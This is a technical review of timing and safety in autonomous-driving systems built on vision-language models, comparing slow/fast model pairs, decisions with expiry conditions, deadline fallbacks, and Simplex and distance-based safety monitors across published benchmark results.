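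The test used recorded scenes from NAVSIM v2. The scenes did not advance while the model computed, but a plan that missed the time limit scored zero. Under the 180 ms limit, SlackDrive scored 2.2 points more than the best fixed setting, while the full model, which averaged 226 ms, scored zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a setting small enough to meet the limit. Under a 130 ms limit the advantage was larger, but its size is uncertain because the paper gives two pairs of scores, 63.0 against 76.7 and 53.0 against 68.4.

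The method predicts the next latency from recent ones. When slow calls came at random, it did worse than a fixed setting. It also works towards a limit set by the developer and does not calculate how soon the car will reach a pedestrian. A smaller setting can be dangerous too. In 1,052 scenes, the smallest setting produced a plan with a collision that a larger one avoided. The system still needs a timer and a fallback.

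### Does the reasoning earn its time?

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* reports better results with reasoning. In difficult cases, the reasoning model's planned positions were on average 0.868 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 m for a model that outputs only a trajectory. This open-loop result is the 12% improvement mentioned earlier. If the accompanying closed-loop tests used AlpaSim's default setting, the simulator paused while the model reasoned, so reasoning time did not delay the car's response.

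TacitVLA suggests that these gains may come from training on written reasoning rather than from producing it at run time. A model that outputs only a trajectory lacks both, so comparing a reasoning model with it does not show which one helped. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the gain in the overall score came from the training.

The strongest evidence against large reasoning models comes from a much smaller model without language. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a driving policy with 68 million parameters scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which have about 150 times as many. Its only inputs are the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. It was trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, whereas Alpamayo 1 used 80,000 hours of selected recordings.

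AlpaSim pauses the simulated world while a model computes, which favours the slower model in this comparison. The small policy is a Latent TransFuser, the same type of network as LTF, which computed a plan in about 0.06 s on the test van. If the simulated world kept moving, the small policy's lead over Alpamayo would probably grow.

But the result does not isolate the effect of language, because the models differ in training data, cameras and design. About seven hours of the small policy's training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it with the simulator's images. Details outside the model can also greatly change AlpaSim scores. In reference runs that Lu and colleagues cite, the driving model VaVAM scored 11.0% with one controller and 31.4% with another, a difference more than three times the gain from learning to reason. Scoring rules change as well. NVIDIA's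 *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) records a correction in October 2026, after which the organisers, who include KE:SAI, re-evaluated all official results.

Supporters of reasoning can reply that such tests contain too few of the scenes developers want a language model for. *World Engine* (2026) argues that the scarcity of dangerous, unusual events in driving data limits how reliable a driving model can become. KE:SAI also notes that driving data consist mostly of ordinary driving. A test on 910 AlpaSim scenes of 20 seconds covers about five hours. If the scenes were a random sample, an event that a driver meets once in 1,000 hours would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing.

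The scenes are not entirely random, though. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* describes its evaluation as focused on rare situations, such as complex intersections, cars cutting in and bad weather, and lists a test on 910 AlpaSim scenarios. Drivers still meet these difficult situations far more often than a truck about to lose its cargo. It therefore remains plausible that reasoning helps in very unusual scenes, but this evaluation does not show that it does.

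*World Engine* offers a possible alternative to reasoning. It generates synthetic dangerous interactions and uses them to train existing driving models further. If that works well enough, a small, fast policy could learn to handle many rare scenes without writing out any reasoning. It would still have to cope with scenes that nobody thought to generate, where general knowledge should be most valuable.

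The evidence so far is stronger for training a model on reasoning than for making the car wait while the model writes its reasoning out. A team that wants the car to wait should compare the same model with and without written reasoning, on rare scenes and in a simulation that keeps running while the model computes. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions.

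## Running a slow model beside a fast one

A car does not have to wait for a large model before each command if a smaller model drives in the meantime. The large model updates its interpretation of the scene a few times a second or less often. At every control tick, the small model combines the newest camera image with the large model's last finished interpretation. The small model therefore always works from partly outdated information.

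### What the slow model passes on

In the 2024 systems, the slow and fast models exchanged little information. In DriveVLM-Dual, the two-part version of DriveVLM, the VLM passed a coarse trajectory to a conventional planner. The VLM had 2 billion parameters and took 300 ms per answer even after heavy optimisation, according to *ETA* (Hamdan, Sima and colleagues, 2025). In AD-H, the slow model passed a command such as "turn left" to a smaller language model, which worked out the waypoints.

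Also in 2024, Chen, Ding and colleagues presented AsyncDriver in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*. AsyncDriver feeds a set of guidance features from a 13-billion-parameter language model into a fast trajectory planner. Features are the numbers a neural network uses to represent what it has extracted from its input. On 279 difficult scenarios in the simulator nuPlan, AsyncDriver scored 65.0, against 62.1 for GameFormer, a similar planner without a language model. It still scored more than a point above GameFormer when it called the language model only once per scenario, about every 15 seconds.

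Guidance that stays useful for 15 seconds is very unlikely to be about a sudden hazard, such as a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The detailed scores are consistent with this. AsyncDriver was better at staying on the drivable area (94.6 against 93.5) but slightly worse at avoiding at-fault collisions (85.1 against 86.0).

ETA's large model is a vision encoder without language, which processes the image from half a second ago. A forecasting step estimates what the encoder's features would be now, given the car's speed, target points and planned action. A small encoder processes the current image, and a third network turns both sets of features into a path. On Bench2Drive, this design cut latency from 102 to 50 ms but lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5. With the true current features in place of the forecast, the score was 74.1, so most of the loss came from imperfect forecasting.

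In AutoMoT, Huang and colleagues pass the large model's key-value cache, the stored intermediate results described in the previous section, to a separate network of 1.6 billion parameters. This network, the action expert, also reads current camera and lidar data. The large model, a 4-billion-parameter VLM, keeps its original weights. When the cached context was one second old, the average error of planned positions rose only from 0.322 to 0.324 m. The test was open-loop, and an average over ordinary driving is weak evidence of how the system would handle sudden events.

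The VLM in *ROSE-Drive* proposes a task, such as passing an obstacle. A program for that task then calculates the path and timing from current measurements, often together with a separate driving model.

| System | What the fast part receives | Slow model | Fast part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-Dual (2024) | Coarse trajectory | VLM, 2 billion parameters | Conventional planner |
| AsyncDriver (2024) | Guidance features | Language model, 13 billion | Neural trajectory planner |
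| ETA (2025) | Predicted image features | Large vision encoder | Small vision encoder and action network |
| AutoMoT (2026) | Internal cache | VLM, 4 billion | Action expert, 1.6 billion |
| ROSE-Drive (2026) | Proposed task | VLM, 2 billion | Driving model and manoeuvre programs |

A cache carries far more information than a decision, but the fast model learns to use the output of one particular slow model, so a team that replaces the slow model has to retrain the fast one. Giving the fast model better features can also make driving worse. When Hamdan and colleagues gave ETA the true features only after training, its driving score fell from 69.5 to 60.7, because the fast part had learned to work with flawed forecasts. A decision in a fixed vocabulary avoids this problem, and an engineer can read it in a log. ROSE-Drive connects to four different driving models without retraining any of them.

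### Thinking at 5 Hz and acting at 20 Hz

The most detailed test of a cache-based pair is *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, from July 2026. The test uses CARLA, where a tick lasts 50 ms. The system builds on LMDrive, whose 7-billion-parameter language model runs only on every second tick. It leaves that model's weights unchanged and adds an action expert with 337 million parameters.

1. At every tick, an image network compresses the newest sensor data into four tokens, which takes about 25 ms.
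2. At every fourth tick, or five times per simulated second, the language model processes these four tokens and adds the results to its cache. This takes about 21 ms. The model rebuilds the whole cache only in special cases, such as a new navigation instruction.
3. At every tick, the action expert reads the cache in about 8 ms. It also receives the four current image tokens and a token that contains the car's speed, target point, previous plan and previous command. From these it predicts five waypoints.
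4. A conventional controller steers the car along the waypoints.

The language model never reads the expert's tokens, so the cache stays valid no matter how often the expert runs. The model computation takes 32 ms per tick, regardless of how much history the cache holds. LMDrive reprocesses its whole history at each call, which takes 89 ms for 40 frames and 169 ms for 100.

The expert has to work with a cache that lags behind the current image, so during training the researchers hid a random number of recent frames from it. For an image at frame j, the visible cache ended at frame j − δ, with δ drawn anew for each example from zero up to a fixed maximum. The expert had to predict the correct waypoints from this older context and the current image, and so learned to use the image to correct the older context.

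The closed-loop test used 32 short routes in the town where the expert had trained. The middle column of the table shows a control in which the expert ran only on every second tick, as LMDrive does. That column reports a single run, while the other columns average two runs.

| Measure | LMDrive, every second tick | Expert, every second tick | Expert, every tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route completion | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
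| Infraction factor (1 means no infractions) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Route deviations per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Timeouts per km | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Red-light violations per km | No figure | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 10.3 | No figure | 2.2 |
| Driving outside the lane, per km | 7.9 | No figure | 1.1 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 3.2 | No figure | 11.2 |

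The new system finished nearly every route, but it hit another vehicle about every 90 m, compared with every 310 m for LMDrive. The driving score barely reflects the additional collisions because better route completion offset the penalties.

### Why fresher control was not safer

Running the expert at every tick mainly improved how well the car followed its route. Compared with the control experiment, the car left its route less than half as often and almost never ran out of time. Frequent correction can solve these problems because the right action is clear once the car's position is known. Merging into a line of cars also requires judging who will yield, and repeating a poor judgement 20 times a second doesn't make it more accurate.

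The expert had little chance to learn that judgement because its training clips came from short routes in one town and contained few busy junctions with traffic lights. The researchers conclude that it drives through traffic it has not learned to handle safely. They also kept the controller settings from the slower LMDrive agent, which may have contributed.

Part of the increase in collisions comes from exposure, because LMDrive usually failed early and so met less traffic. Counting collisions per kilometre corrects for the distance driven, but not for how difficult those kilometres were. The control experiment has no vehicle-collision figure, so the increase can't be divided between the new expert and the higher rate. The infraction factor suggests that the expert contributed more, since it fell from 0.80 to 0.45 when the expert replaced LMDrive's own output network at the same rate, and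 only from 0.45 to 0.37 when the expert then ran at every tick.

Tests on eight longer routes in an unfamiliar town confirm that finishing a route is a poor measure of safety. LMDrive had a route completion of 12.7% and a driving score of 6.0, which it earned largely by standing still. The system compared with it had a route completion of 85.4% but a driving score of only 3.0.

The experiment also provides less evidence about slow reasoning than the paper's title suggests. The cache was never more than three ticks, or 0.15 s, behind the newest image, and the language model wrote no text. A VLM that reasons for a second would leave the expert with much older context. CARLA also paused the simulation until each answer arrived. The complete software took 58 ms per step, longer than the 50 ms tick, so in real time it would have acted about 17 times a second.

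### SWIFT's three timing conditions

SWIFT, the planner from the delay tests, works with much older context. It contains no language model, but its timing rules apply to any pairing of a slow model with a fast one. Its slow half is a 2-billion-parameter video model trained to predict how the car's camera views will change. The video model runs on its own graphics processor and passes on a new cache every second. On another processor, a 0.3-billion-parameter action model combines the latest cache with current images from all cameras.

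Wang and colleagues state three conditions for this schedule:

T_p ≥ T_u + τ_w,  τ_w ≤ T_u,  τ_a ≤ Δ

- T_p is the predictive span, or how far ahead the slow model learned to anticipate.
- T_u is the time between the starts of two slow updates.
- τ_w is the time a slow update takes, including the transfer between the processors.
- τ_a is the time the fast model takes for one decision.
- Δ is the time between two fast decisions.

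The first condition ensures that the slow model anticipates far enough ahead to cover the time until the next update. The second prevents updates from piling up. If each update took 1.05 s but a new one was due every second, the context would be a second older after 20 updates, unless the system skipped one. The third requires the fast model to finish before its next decision is due.

| Condition | NAVSIM (recorded scenes) | Bench2Drive (closed loop) |
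|---|---|---|
| T_p ≥ T_u + τ_w | 2.0 s ≥ 1.76 s, met | 2.0 s ≥ 1.94 s, met |
| τ_w ≤ T_u | 0.76 s ≤ 1.0 s, met | 0.94 s ≤ 1.0 s, met |
| τ_a ≤ Δ | 102 ms ≤ 500 ms, met | 110 ms > 100 ms, missed by 10 ms |

The miss has no effect on the published Bench2Drive score, because the simulator waits for each fast decision. In a car, the planner would make about nine decisions a second instead of ten, and every command would take effect late. In the earlier test, a 100 ms delay lowered the score by almost five points.

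The slowest update on Bench2Drive took 945 ms, which met the second condition with 55 ms to spare. But Wang and colleagues timed only eight updates, on a processor that ran nothing else. Even with all eight on time, the true rate of late updates could be as high as 31%, by the formula used earlier for late plans.

The action model starts using a cache when the images behind it are 1 s old and stops when they are 1.9 s old. At 50 km/h, the car travels 26 m in 1.9 s. SWIFT's training on Bench2Drive covered all ten cache ages from 1.0 to 1.9 s. Wang and colleagues varied the predictive span, or how far ahead the forecast reaches, and tested each version on NAVSIM with context 1.5 s old. A span of 2 s scored 90.9, compared with 89.2 for 1 s and 89.7 for 4 s.

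Current images make up for much of the context's age. On NAVSIM, the score stayed within 0.2 points as the context aged from zero to 1.5 s. Without current images, the score dropped from 90.8 to 87.8 over the same range. The effect was larger in closed-loop tests, where removing the images cut the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios from 88% to 62%.

### Weak points of such pairs

Features from an older image can miss changes that are hard to forecast even half a second ahead. In scenarios with traffic signs and signals, ETA succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 59% when the large encoder processed the current image. ETA's small encoder alone reached 45%, so adding the older features did not help.

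The fast model may also have to use context older than any it was trained on, for example if the slow model crashes. On NAVSIM, SWIFT's score fell to 89.4 with context 2.0 s old, just outside its trained range, and if updates stopped, the context would soon be older than that. After a restart, SWIFT needs about seven seconds of images before it can drive, and the car has to stand still while it collects them.

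**Disagreement.** The parts of a system can issue incompatible commands. In one ROSE-Drive run, a manoeuvre program had merged the car into traffic at 10.9 m/s. The driving model due to take over had a speed cap of 9.7 m/s and commanded full braking. An immediate handover would have made the car brake hard in front of the cars behind it. Instead, the system let the program continue until its checks passed 0.4 s later, then tried the driving model briefly before handing over completely.

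Such checks appear to reduce collisions with vehicles. On 62 Bench2Drive routes, the full system had none, while a version that handed over immediately had four. The team had used the same benchmark to develop the system, so the full system's result is probably optimistic.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* suggests using disagreement between the fast and slow models as a warning signal, but does not test this. Agreement would be weak evidence of safety because the fast model reads the slow model's cache and may inherit its errors.

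A background call to the slow model can still delay the car's response if both models share a processor. ROSE-Drive calls a vision-language model at every fifth control step and reports measurements of the complete system on a single RTX 5090.

| Driving model | Median latency | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 171 ms | 180 ms |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 107 ms | 340 ms |
| SimLingo alone | 521 ms | 660 ms |
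| SimLingo with ROSE-Drive | 103 ms | 840 ms |

The median fell because the system skips the driving model on most steps. The slowest tenth of the steps became slower, partly because of the periodic VLM calls. With SimLingo, one step in ten takes 840 ms or longer, which is too slow for the emergency stop calculated earlier. An engineer who looked only at the median would miss this and choose ROSE-Drive for both models. SWIFT avoids competition for the processor by using a second one, which adds cost and power consumption in a car.

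### An emergency stop and an overtake

SWIFT's timings show which decisions the slow and fast models in a pair can each make. The slow path can take up to 2.1 s to respond to an event. If the event happens just after the slow model has taken its images, one second passes before it takes new ones and another before the action model can use the result. The decision itself then takes 0.11 s. The fast path takes at most about 0.22 s, because an event may just miss one decision and have to wait for the next. Neither figure includes delays from the camera, publishing or the brakes.

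| Decision | Time budget | Slow path, 2.1 s | Fast path, 0.22 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stop for a queue 250 m ahead | 3.7 s | In time | In time |
| Starting an overtake | 2.1 s | No reserve | In time |
| Aborting an overtake | 0.9 s | Too late | In time |
| Emergency stop for a pedestrian 20 m ahead | 0.57 s, or 0.28 s with slow brakes | Too late | In time if the other stages are fast |

In an emergency stop at 50 km/h, the car would reach the pedestrian after 1.4 s. Even if the slow model takes its images the moment the pedestrian steps out, its result arrives after 1.1 s, about half a second too late to stop, so the fast model has to make this decision alone. With slow brakes, the fast model leaves only 0.06 s for the camera and publishing stages. On the test van, the delay before the fastest planner began to compute exceeded the whole time budget.

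The slow model can still make an emergency less likely. If it recognises children playing near the kerb, it can propose slowing to 30 km/h several seconds before anyone steps out, which more than triples the time available to react.

The slow model can judge whether to overtake at all, for example by telling a slow tractor from the end of a queue. It should not choose the moment to pull out, because its worst-case latency takes up all the available time in the earlier example. The fast model therefore has to measure the gap again before the car moves out. Limited sensor range affects both models equally.

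Once the car has pulled out, it must be able to finish the manoeuvre even if the slow model stops proposing it. In one simulated run, ROSE-Drive's VLM proposed going around an obstacle in the car's lane. The car waited for oncoming traffic and then moved into the other lane. Two seconds later, the VLM no longer proposed the manoeuvre, although the car was still 2.63 m to the side of its original lane. The system kept the task active, and four seconds later the car was back in its original lane. A system that dropped the task when the VLM stopped proposing it could have left the car in the oncoming lane.

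ETA's results in these two kinds of scenario support letting the fast part make the final decision, but they also show that the large model helps.

| Version of ETA | Success in overtaking | Success in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Large encoder on the current image | 54.7% | 66.7% |
| Both encoders (the complete pair) | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| Small encoder only | 41.0% | 47.1% |
| Large encoder's forecast only | 17.5% | 16.4% |

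The car missed sudden changes without the small encoder, and usually crashed or failed in some other way. Without the large one, it did worse even at emergency braking. Hamdan and colleagues suggest that the large encoder covers the predictable part of the scene, leaving the small one to detect surprises. Each single-encoder version had only one run, so the benefit of adding the large encoder is less certain than the harm of removing the small one.

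A team can therefore leave a decision to the slow model if the slow path's worst-case delay fits the time budget and the car can safely carry on without an answer. Interpreting an unusual scene far ahead, choosing a lane well before a junction and proposing an overtake can meet these conditions. The fast model should handle emergency braking, choosing when to pull out and aborting a manoeuvre. It can also be wrong, as the vehicle collisions in the 20 Hz experiment show, so its commands need a check that does not depend on either model.

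## Guarding against late and wrong decisions

A driving model's decision may reach the controller after the scene has changed, or it may arrive on time and be wrong. These faults need different guards because a timer blocks any late decision, even a sensible one, but doesn't catch a wrong decision that arrives within the limit.

### Decisions that expire

A bare command such as "change lane" doesn't indicate how long it stays valid. A developer can require the model to give each decision an expiry time, conditions that must stay true, conditions that cancel it, and a fallback. A simple program can then check at every step whether the car may still act on the decision.

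*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) describes such a system for motorways. A program calculates where each possible action, such as slowing down or changing lane, would lead over the next few seconds. It adds worse versions of these futures, in which the car ahead brakes hard, a neighbouring car cuts in or something blocks the lane. A formula ranks the futures, and a language model in the cloud picks one from a shortlist.

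The system stores the choice as a "typed" forecast, in which every field has a fixed format. One condition might require a gap of at least 12 m to the car ahead, and another might cancel the forecast if the time to collision falls below 2 s. If the program cannot read a field, it discards the forecast and takes the action that the formula ranked highest.

A forecast becomes invalid as soon as one of these four statements is true:

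- t > t_issue + h, where t is the current step, t_issue the step at which the forecast was issued, and h the horizon in steps.
- d > τ, where d is a "drift score" from 0 to 1 and τ is the drift that the system tolerates.
- A condition that must stay true is false.
- A cancelling condition is true.

The drift score rises when the gap ahead or the time to collision is smaller than the forecast assumed, or when the car is in a different lane. Each forecast has an authority level, which sets τ but does not affect the other three tests. Once a forecast is invalid, the car takes the fallback action within one step and the system requests a new forecast.

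### What a longer horizon changes

Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit as effective lag:

L_eff = L_sel + L_dec − H

L_sel is the average time the language model takes to select a forecast. L_dec is the average time of a second language-model call, which decides how to apply the forecast at the current step. H is the horizon in seconds. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The two calls together take the effective lag plus H.

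| Horizon | Effective lag | Time for both calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about four seconds at every horizon, so the effective lag fell only because the formula subtracts a larger number. A lag of zero means that the next forecast can be ready when the current one lapses, not that the car reacts without delay. If a four-second forecast starts when the answer arrives, the scene it is based on could be almost eight seconds old when the forecast lapses, and a car at 100 km/h would have travelled about 220 m. Only the conditions can protect the car from changes in the scene during that time.

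The experiment used highway-env, a simple motorway simulator that waits for the program before each step, so the car was not under this time pressure. Each step lasts one simulated second, so the conditions are checked only once a second, or every 28 m at 100 km/h.

No car crashed at any of the five horizons, but each was tested in only ten 20-second runs. Ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26% per run, at 95% confidence, so the test could not reveal a difference in safety. Qiu and Schotten do not claim one, but they credit the validity and cancelling conditions with preventing crashes because changing the other settings had no effect. That inference is weak, since GPT-5.4 mini also avoided every crash when it chose each action directly, without a forecast or any conditions. Testing it would require removing the conditions in traffic dangerous enough to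 cause crashes.

Longer horizons reduced speed, which was about a third lower with the longest horizon than with the shortest. Slow models would also need impractically long horizons. With a 3 s horizon, DeepSeek-v4-flash had an effective lag of 51 s, so its two calls took about 54 s.

### When the answer misses its deadline

If a forecast expires before the next answer arrives, the system has to stop waiting. A program called a deadline handler does this by starting the fallback when a timer runs out.

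*Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) describes a simulated driving coach with a deadline for its language model's responses. Every 100 ms, a Llama 3 model receives the car's speed and position. It then leaves the simulated driver alone, gives an instruction or operates the car's controls itself. To set the deadlines, the team ran each version of the model 300 times on a workstation and used its slowest response time. The deadlines were 186 ms for the version with 1 billion parameters, 250 ms for 8 billion and 613 ms for 70 billion.

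Some answers still missed these deadlines during the driving tests. Prahlad and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the program using computing time, calls coming in quick succession, and the model taking longer when the car's speed and the driver's behaviour changed quickly. Even under constant conditions, 1% of later responses could exceed a limit that 300 measured responses had met. At ten calls a second, that would be one late answer every ten seconds on average. The slowest measured response is a reasonable starting point for a deadline, but the handler will then have to run regularly, so its fallback must be safe to use that often.

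The fastest model, the 1-billion-parameter version, was also the most dangerous. The car did not stop at a stop sign because the model failed to give the right instructions or to brake, even though its prompt contained the exact distances and speeds at which it had to intervene. A developer should not leave such a rule to a language model, because ordinary code can compare two numbers in far less than a millisecond and get the same result every time.

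Given the same inputs and response times, the coach's software framework always produces the same missed deadlines and fallbacks. An engineer testing it can therefore replay a late answer exactly, which is difficult in a program whose parts run in an unpredictable order.

Timers can also guard other parts of the system. The safety layer in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which runs on a full-size car, triggers emergency braking if camera images stop arriving, if the connection to the car's controls fails, or if the driving model outputs something that is not a valid number. It also brakes if the car leaves a permitted area. The driving model cannot override these checks.

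Emergency braking is a sensible fallback on a closed site at low speed, but on a public road it can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for no visible reason. The "competent and careful" driver in the United Nations regulation needs 1.15 s to start braking and another 0.6 s to reach full force. If that driver is following at the same speed, less than about 43 m (1.5 s) behind, the cars collide, and many drivers follow more closely than that.

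### An overtake with its own abort conditions

Stopping is an even worse fallback during an overtake, because it could leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic. The earlier example shows what a better decision would contain. A car at 100 km/h passes a truck at 80 km/h while another car approaches at 100 km/h. The passing car has to gain 70 m on the truck, which takes 12.6 s.

The two cars approach each other at 200 km/h, ten times the 20 km/h by which the car is faster than the truck. Each metre that the car still has to gain therefore uses up 10 m of the gap to the oncoming car. If x is the distance gained so far, the car may continue as long as the gap is at least

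G_min = 10 × (70 − x) + 83 metres

The 83 m corresponds to the 1.5 s margin used earlier. G_min is 783 m when the car pulls out and 433 m when the two vehicles are level.

If the gap becomes too small, the car has to leave the oncoming lane by whichever route needs less road. The next table compares the two routes, leaving out the margin and response time. The comparison is based on the same braking of 5 m/s² and final gap of 10 m behind the truck as before.

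| Time after pulling out | Position of the car | Gap needed to complete the pass | Gap needed to drop back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 24.5 m behind the truck | 700 m | 60 m |
| 4.4 s | Front bumper at the truck's rear | 455 m | 160 m |
| 6.3 s | Level with the truck | 350 m | 189 m |
| 8.7 s | Rear bumper 3 m ahead of the truck | 215 m | 215 m |
| 10 s | Rear bumper 10 m ahead of the truck | 144 m | 225 m |

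The fallback should change from dropping back to completing the pass after 8.7 s, when completing the pass begins to need less road. Bauske and Fleig's point of no return, where the vehicles are level, would be too early here, because dropping back from there still needs much less road than completing the pass. With gentler braking of 3.3 m/s², the change should come sooner, after 7.6 s.

The complete decision could look like this:

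| Phase | The decision stays valid while | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the truck | The gap, measured again just before pulling out, is at least 783 m, and nobody is overtaking from behind | Stay behind the truck |
| 0 to 8.7 s | The gap is at least G_min and the truck does not speed up | Brake and return behind the truck |
| 8.7 to 12.6 s | The space ahead of the truck is free | Complete the pass if the road allows it, otherwise brake |

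In the first phase, a late answer only means a missed chance to overtake. In the second, a fast system has to check the gap at every control tick. If an oncoming car appears 250 m away when the vehicles are level, this system has 0.9 s to start the abort. If it appears 8.1 s after the overtaking car pulls out, only 0.6 s is left. Both figures assume no safety margin, so the overtaking car should not pull out unless it can see the full 783 m.

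The fast system also has to watch the space behind the truck. If another driver moves up and fills it, the car can no longer drop back. The car should then complete the pass if the gap to the oncoming car is still long enough. Otherwise, both cars have to brake. Dropping back can be dangerous even when the space is free, because the car slows to about 25 km/h before it is far enough behind the truck, and a driver following closely might not expect that.

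A single forecast in Qiu and Schotten's format cannot represent this decision, because its thresholds are fixed while G_min shrinks as the car advances, and because it has only one fallback for the whole horizon. A developer could issue a new forecast for each phase, but a four-second horizon would run out while the car was in the oncoming lane and still just behind the truck. The fallback for each phase therefore has to be ready before the car pulls out, and a late answer from the language model must not trigger braking by itself.

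Some evidence suggests that being able to abort an overtake prevents most head-on crashes but does little to prevent collisions with the slower vehicle. Malayjerdi and colleagues compared a trained decision system that could abort with a conventional planner in 3,000 simulated overtakes. The trained system succeeded in 92.2% of runs and the planner in 52.7%. If every failure was a crash, the trained system hit the oncoming vehicle in about 1% of runs and the planner in about 39%, while they hit the vehicle being overtaken in about 6% and 8%, respectively.

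The other vehicles in these simulations drove at only 4 to 11 km/h. The team also tested the system on a real shuttle bus limited to 15 km/h. The system aborted correctly both times a real car approached, with 20 m to spare when the car drove at 10 km/h and 8.1 m at 20 km/h. Two trials at such low speeds provide little evidence of how the system would perform on a country road.

### A simple controller that can take over

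These timers don't help when the model makes a fast but wrong decision, such as to pull out in front of a truck. The usual defence is the Simplex pattern, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a capable but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not need the model's abilities. It only has to bring the car from its current state to a safe one, which does not require recognising a badly loaded truck or planning a route. The monitor has to switch to the backup while reaching a safe state is still possible. In the overtaking example, the backup would have to be able to drop back and, after 8.7 s, to complete the pass. Being able only to brake in its lane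 would not be enough.

A Simplex monitor detects only the dangers that its developers defined. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most such checks cover collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is physically possible. A command that leads the car smoothly into a closed road could pass all of them. The backup also drives less well than the model, so switching to it too readily makes the driving worse. *Synergistic Simplex* cites a variant in which the backup shares some information with the main controller to reduce needless takeovers.

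In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex switch on LMDrive in the CARLA simulator. The switch's monitor compared the planned path with the navigation instruction. If the model planned to go straight on after an instruction to turn left, for example, a rule-based driver would take over for at least a second. A second rule applied when the car was stuck. Neither rule triggered in 96 logged runs.

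The monitor still seems to have affected the driving. Its software also limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of the maximum at every step. When the researchers gave the model more detailed descriptions of hazards, it steered more sharply to avoid them, and the steering limit restricted these manoeuvres. The driving score was 40.5 without the monitor and 35.7 with it. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a team should test a safety layer in situations where it is not supposed to act, as well as those where it is.

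### Rules about distance and time

The simplest monitors compare a measured distance or time with a threshold. They catch a model that follows too closely or fails to brake for a visible obstacle, whatever the reason for its mistake. They need almost no computing time, and an engineer can tell exactly when they will act.

A badly chosen threshold can make driving worse. Li and colleagues also tested a monitor that triggered emergency braking whenever the time to collision fell below 2 s. On 16 routes with five runs each, the driving score dropped from 32.5 to 22.0. The car completed an average of 34% of the route instead of 45%, and its infraction penalty got worse. It kept braking unnecessarily and starting again until it ran out of time.

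A short calculation shows how easily a fixed threshold goes wrong. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a to stop behind a stationary queue has a time to collision of

TTC = v/(2a)

A monitor that brakes hard whenever the time to collision falls below 2 s would do so during a normal stop. If a car brakes at a comfortable 2.6 m/s² and stops right behind a stationary vehicle, its time to collision falls below 2 s once it slows below 37 km/h. At high speed, the same threshold would trigger braking too late. Even at 8 m/s², a car travelling faster than 115 km/h needs more than 2 s of warning to stop for a stationary obstacle.

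A threshold that grows with speed avoids most of this. The comfortable stop would not cross the United Nations limit for cars that cut in, v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, until the car had slowed to 12 km/h. The RSS distance also grows with speed.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) tested an RSS monitor that requested braking when the car came too close to another road user. The test used SparseDriveV2, a planner without a language model, on 160 CARLA routes with many unusual obstacles. With RSS, the driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. Each route had only one run, so the fall could be chance. RSS also had less control over braking than a real safety layer would have, because its braking took effect only if the resulting trajectory scored higher than the planner's own. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking,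 but the planner's trajectory scored higher and the car hit something.

A monitor based on the model's own uncertainty did worse, with 46.3% of routes successful. It slowed the car only after three uncertain outputs in a row, and in one scene the car hit a pedestrian because the warning did not last that long. A model can also be confident when it is wrong, so its confidence is not an independent check on its decisions.

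### Rejecting a plan without a better one

*AutoAgent0* itself checks each planned trajectory before the car follows it. The check combines the risk of collision, the time to collision, the edges of the road, lane keeping and progress in one score, and rejects trajectories below a threshold. The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time:

| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
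|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the trajectory check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With additional object detection | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Complete system with perfect knowledge of the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The check alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. When it rejected every trajectory, the car could only brake, and it often stayed stopped. Better object detection improved both figures, since the check accepts paths through undetected pedestrians and rejects paths because of falsely detected obstacles. This dependence on detection is the main weakness of every rule about distance. If the check uses the same detections as the driving model, one missed pedestrian can make both fail, so *AutoAgent0* gives the check its own detector.

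Recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or steering around an obstacle, helped the car finish more routes but brought back some collisions. A team has to decide how many more crashes it would accept to finish more routes, and a combined driving score does not show this trade-off.

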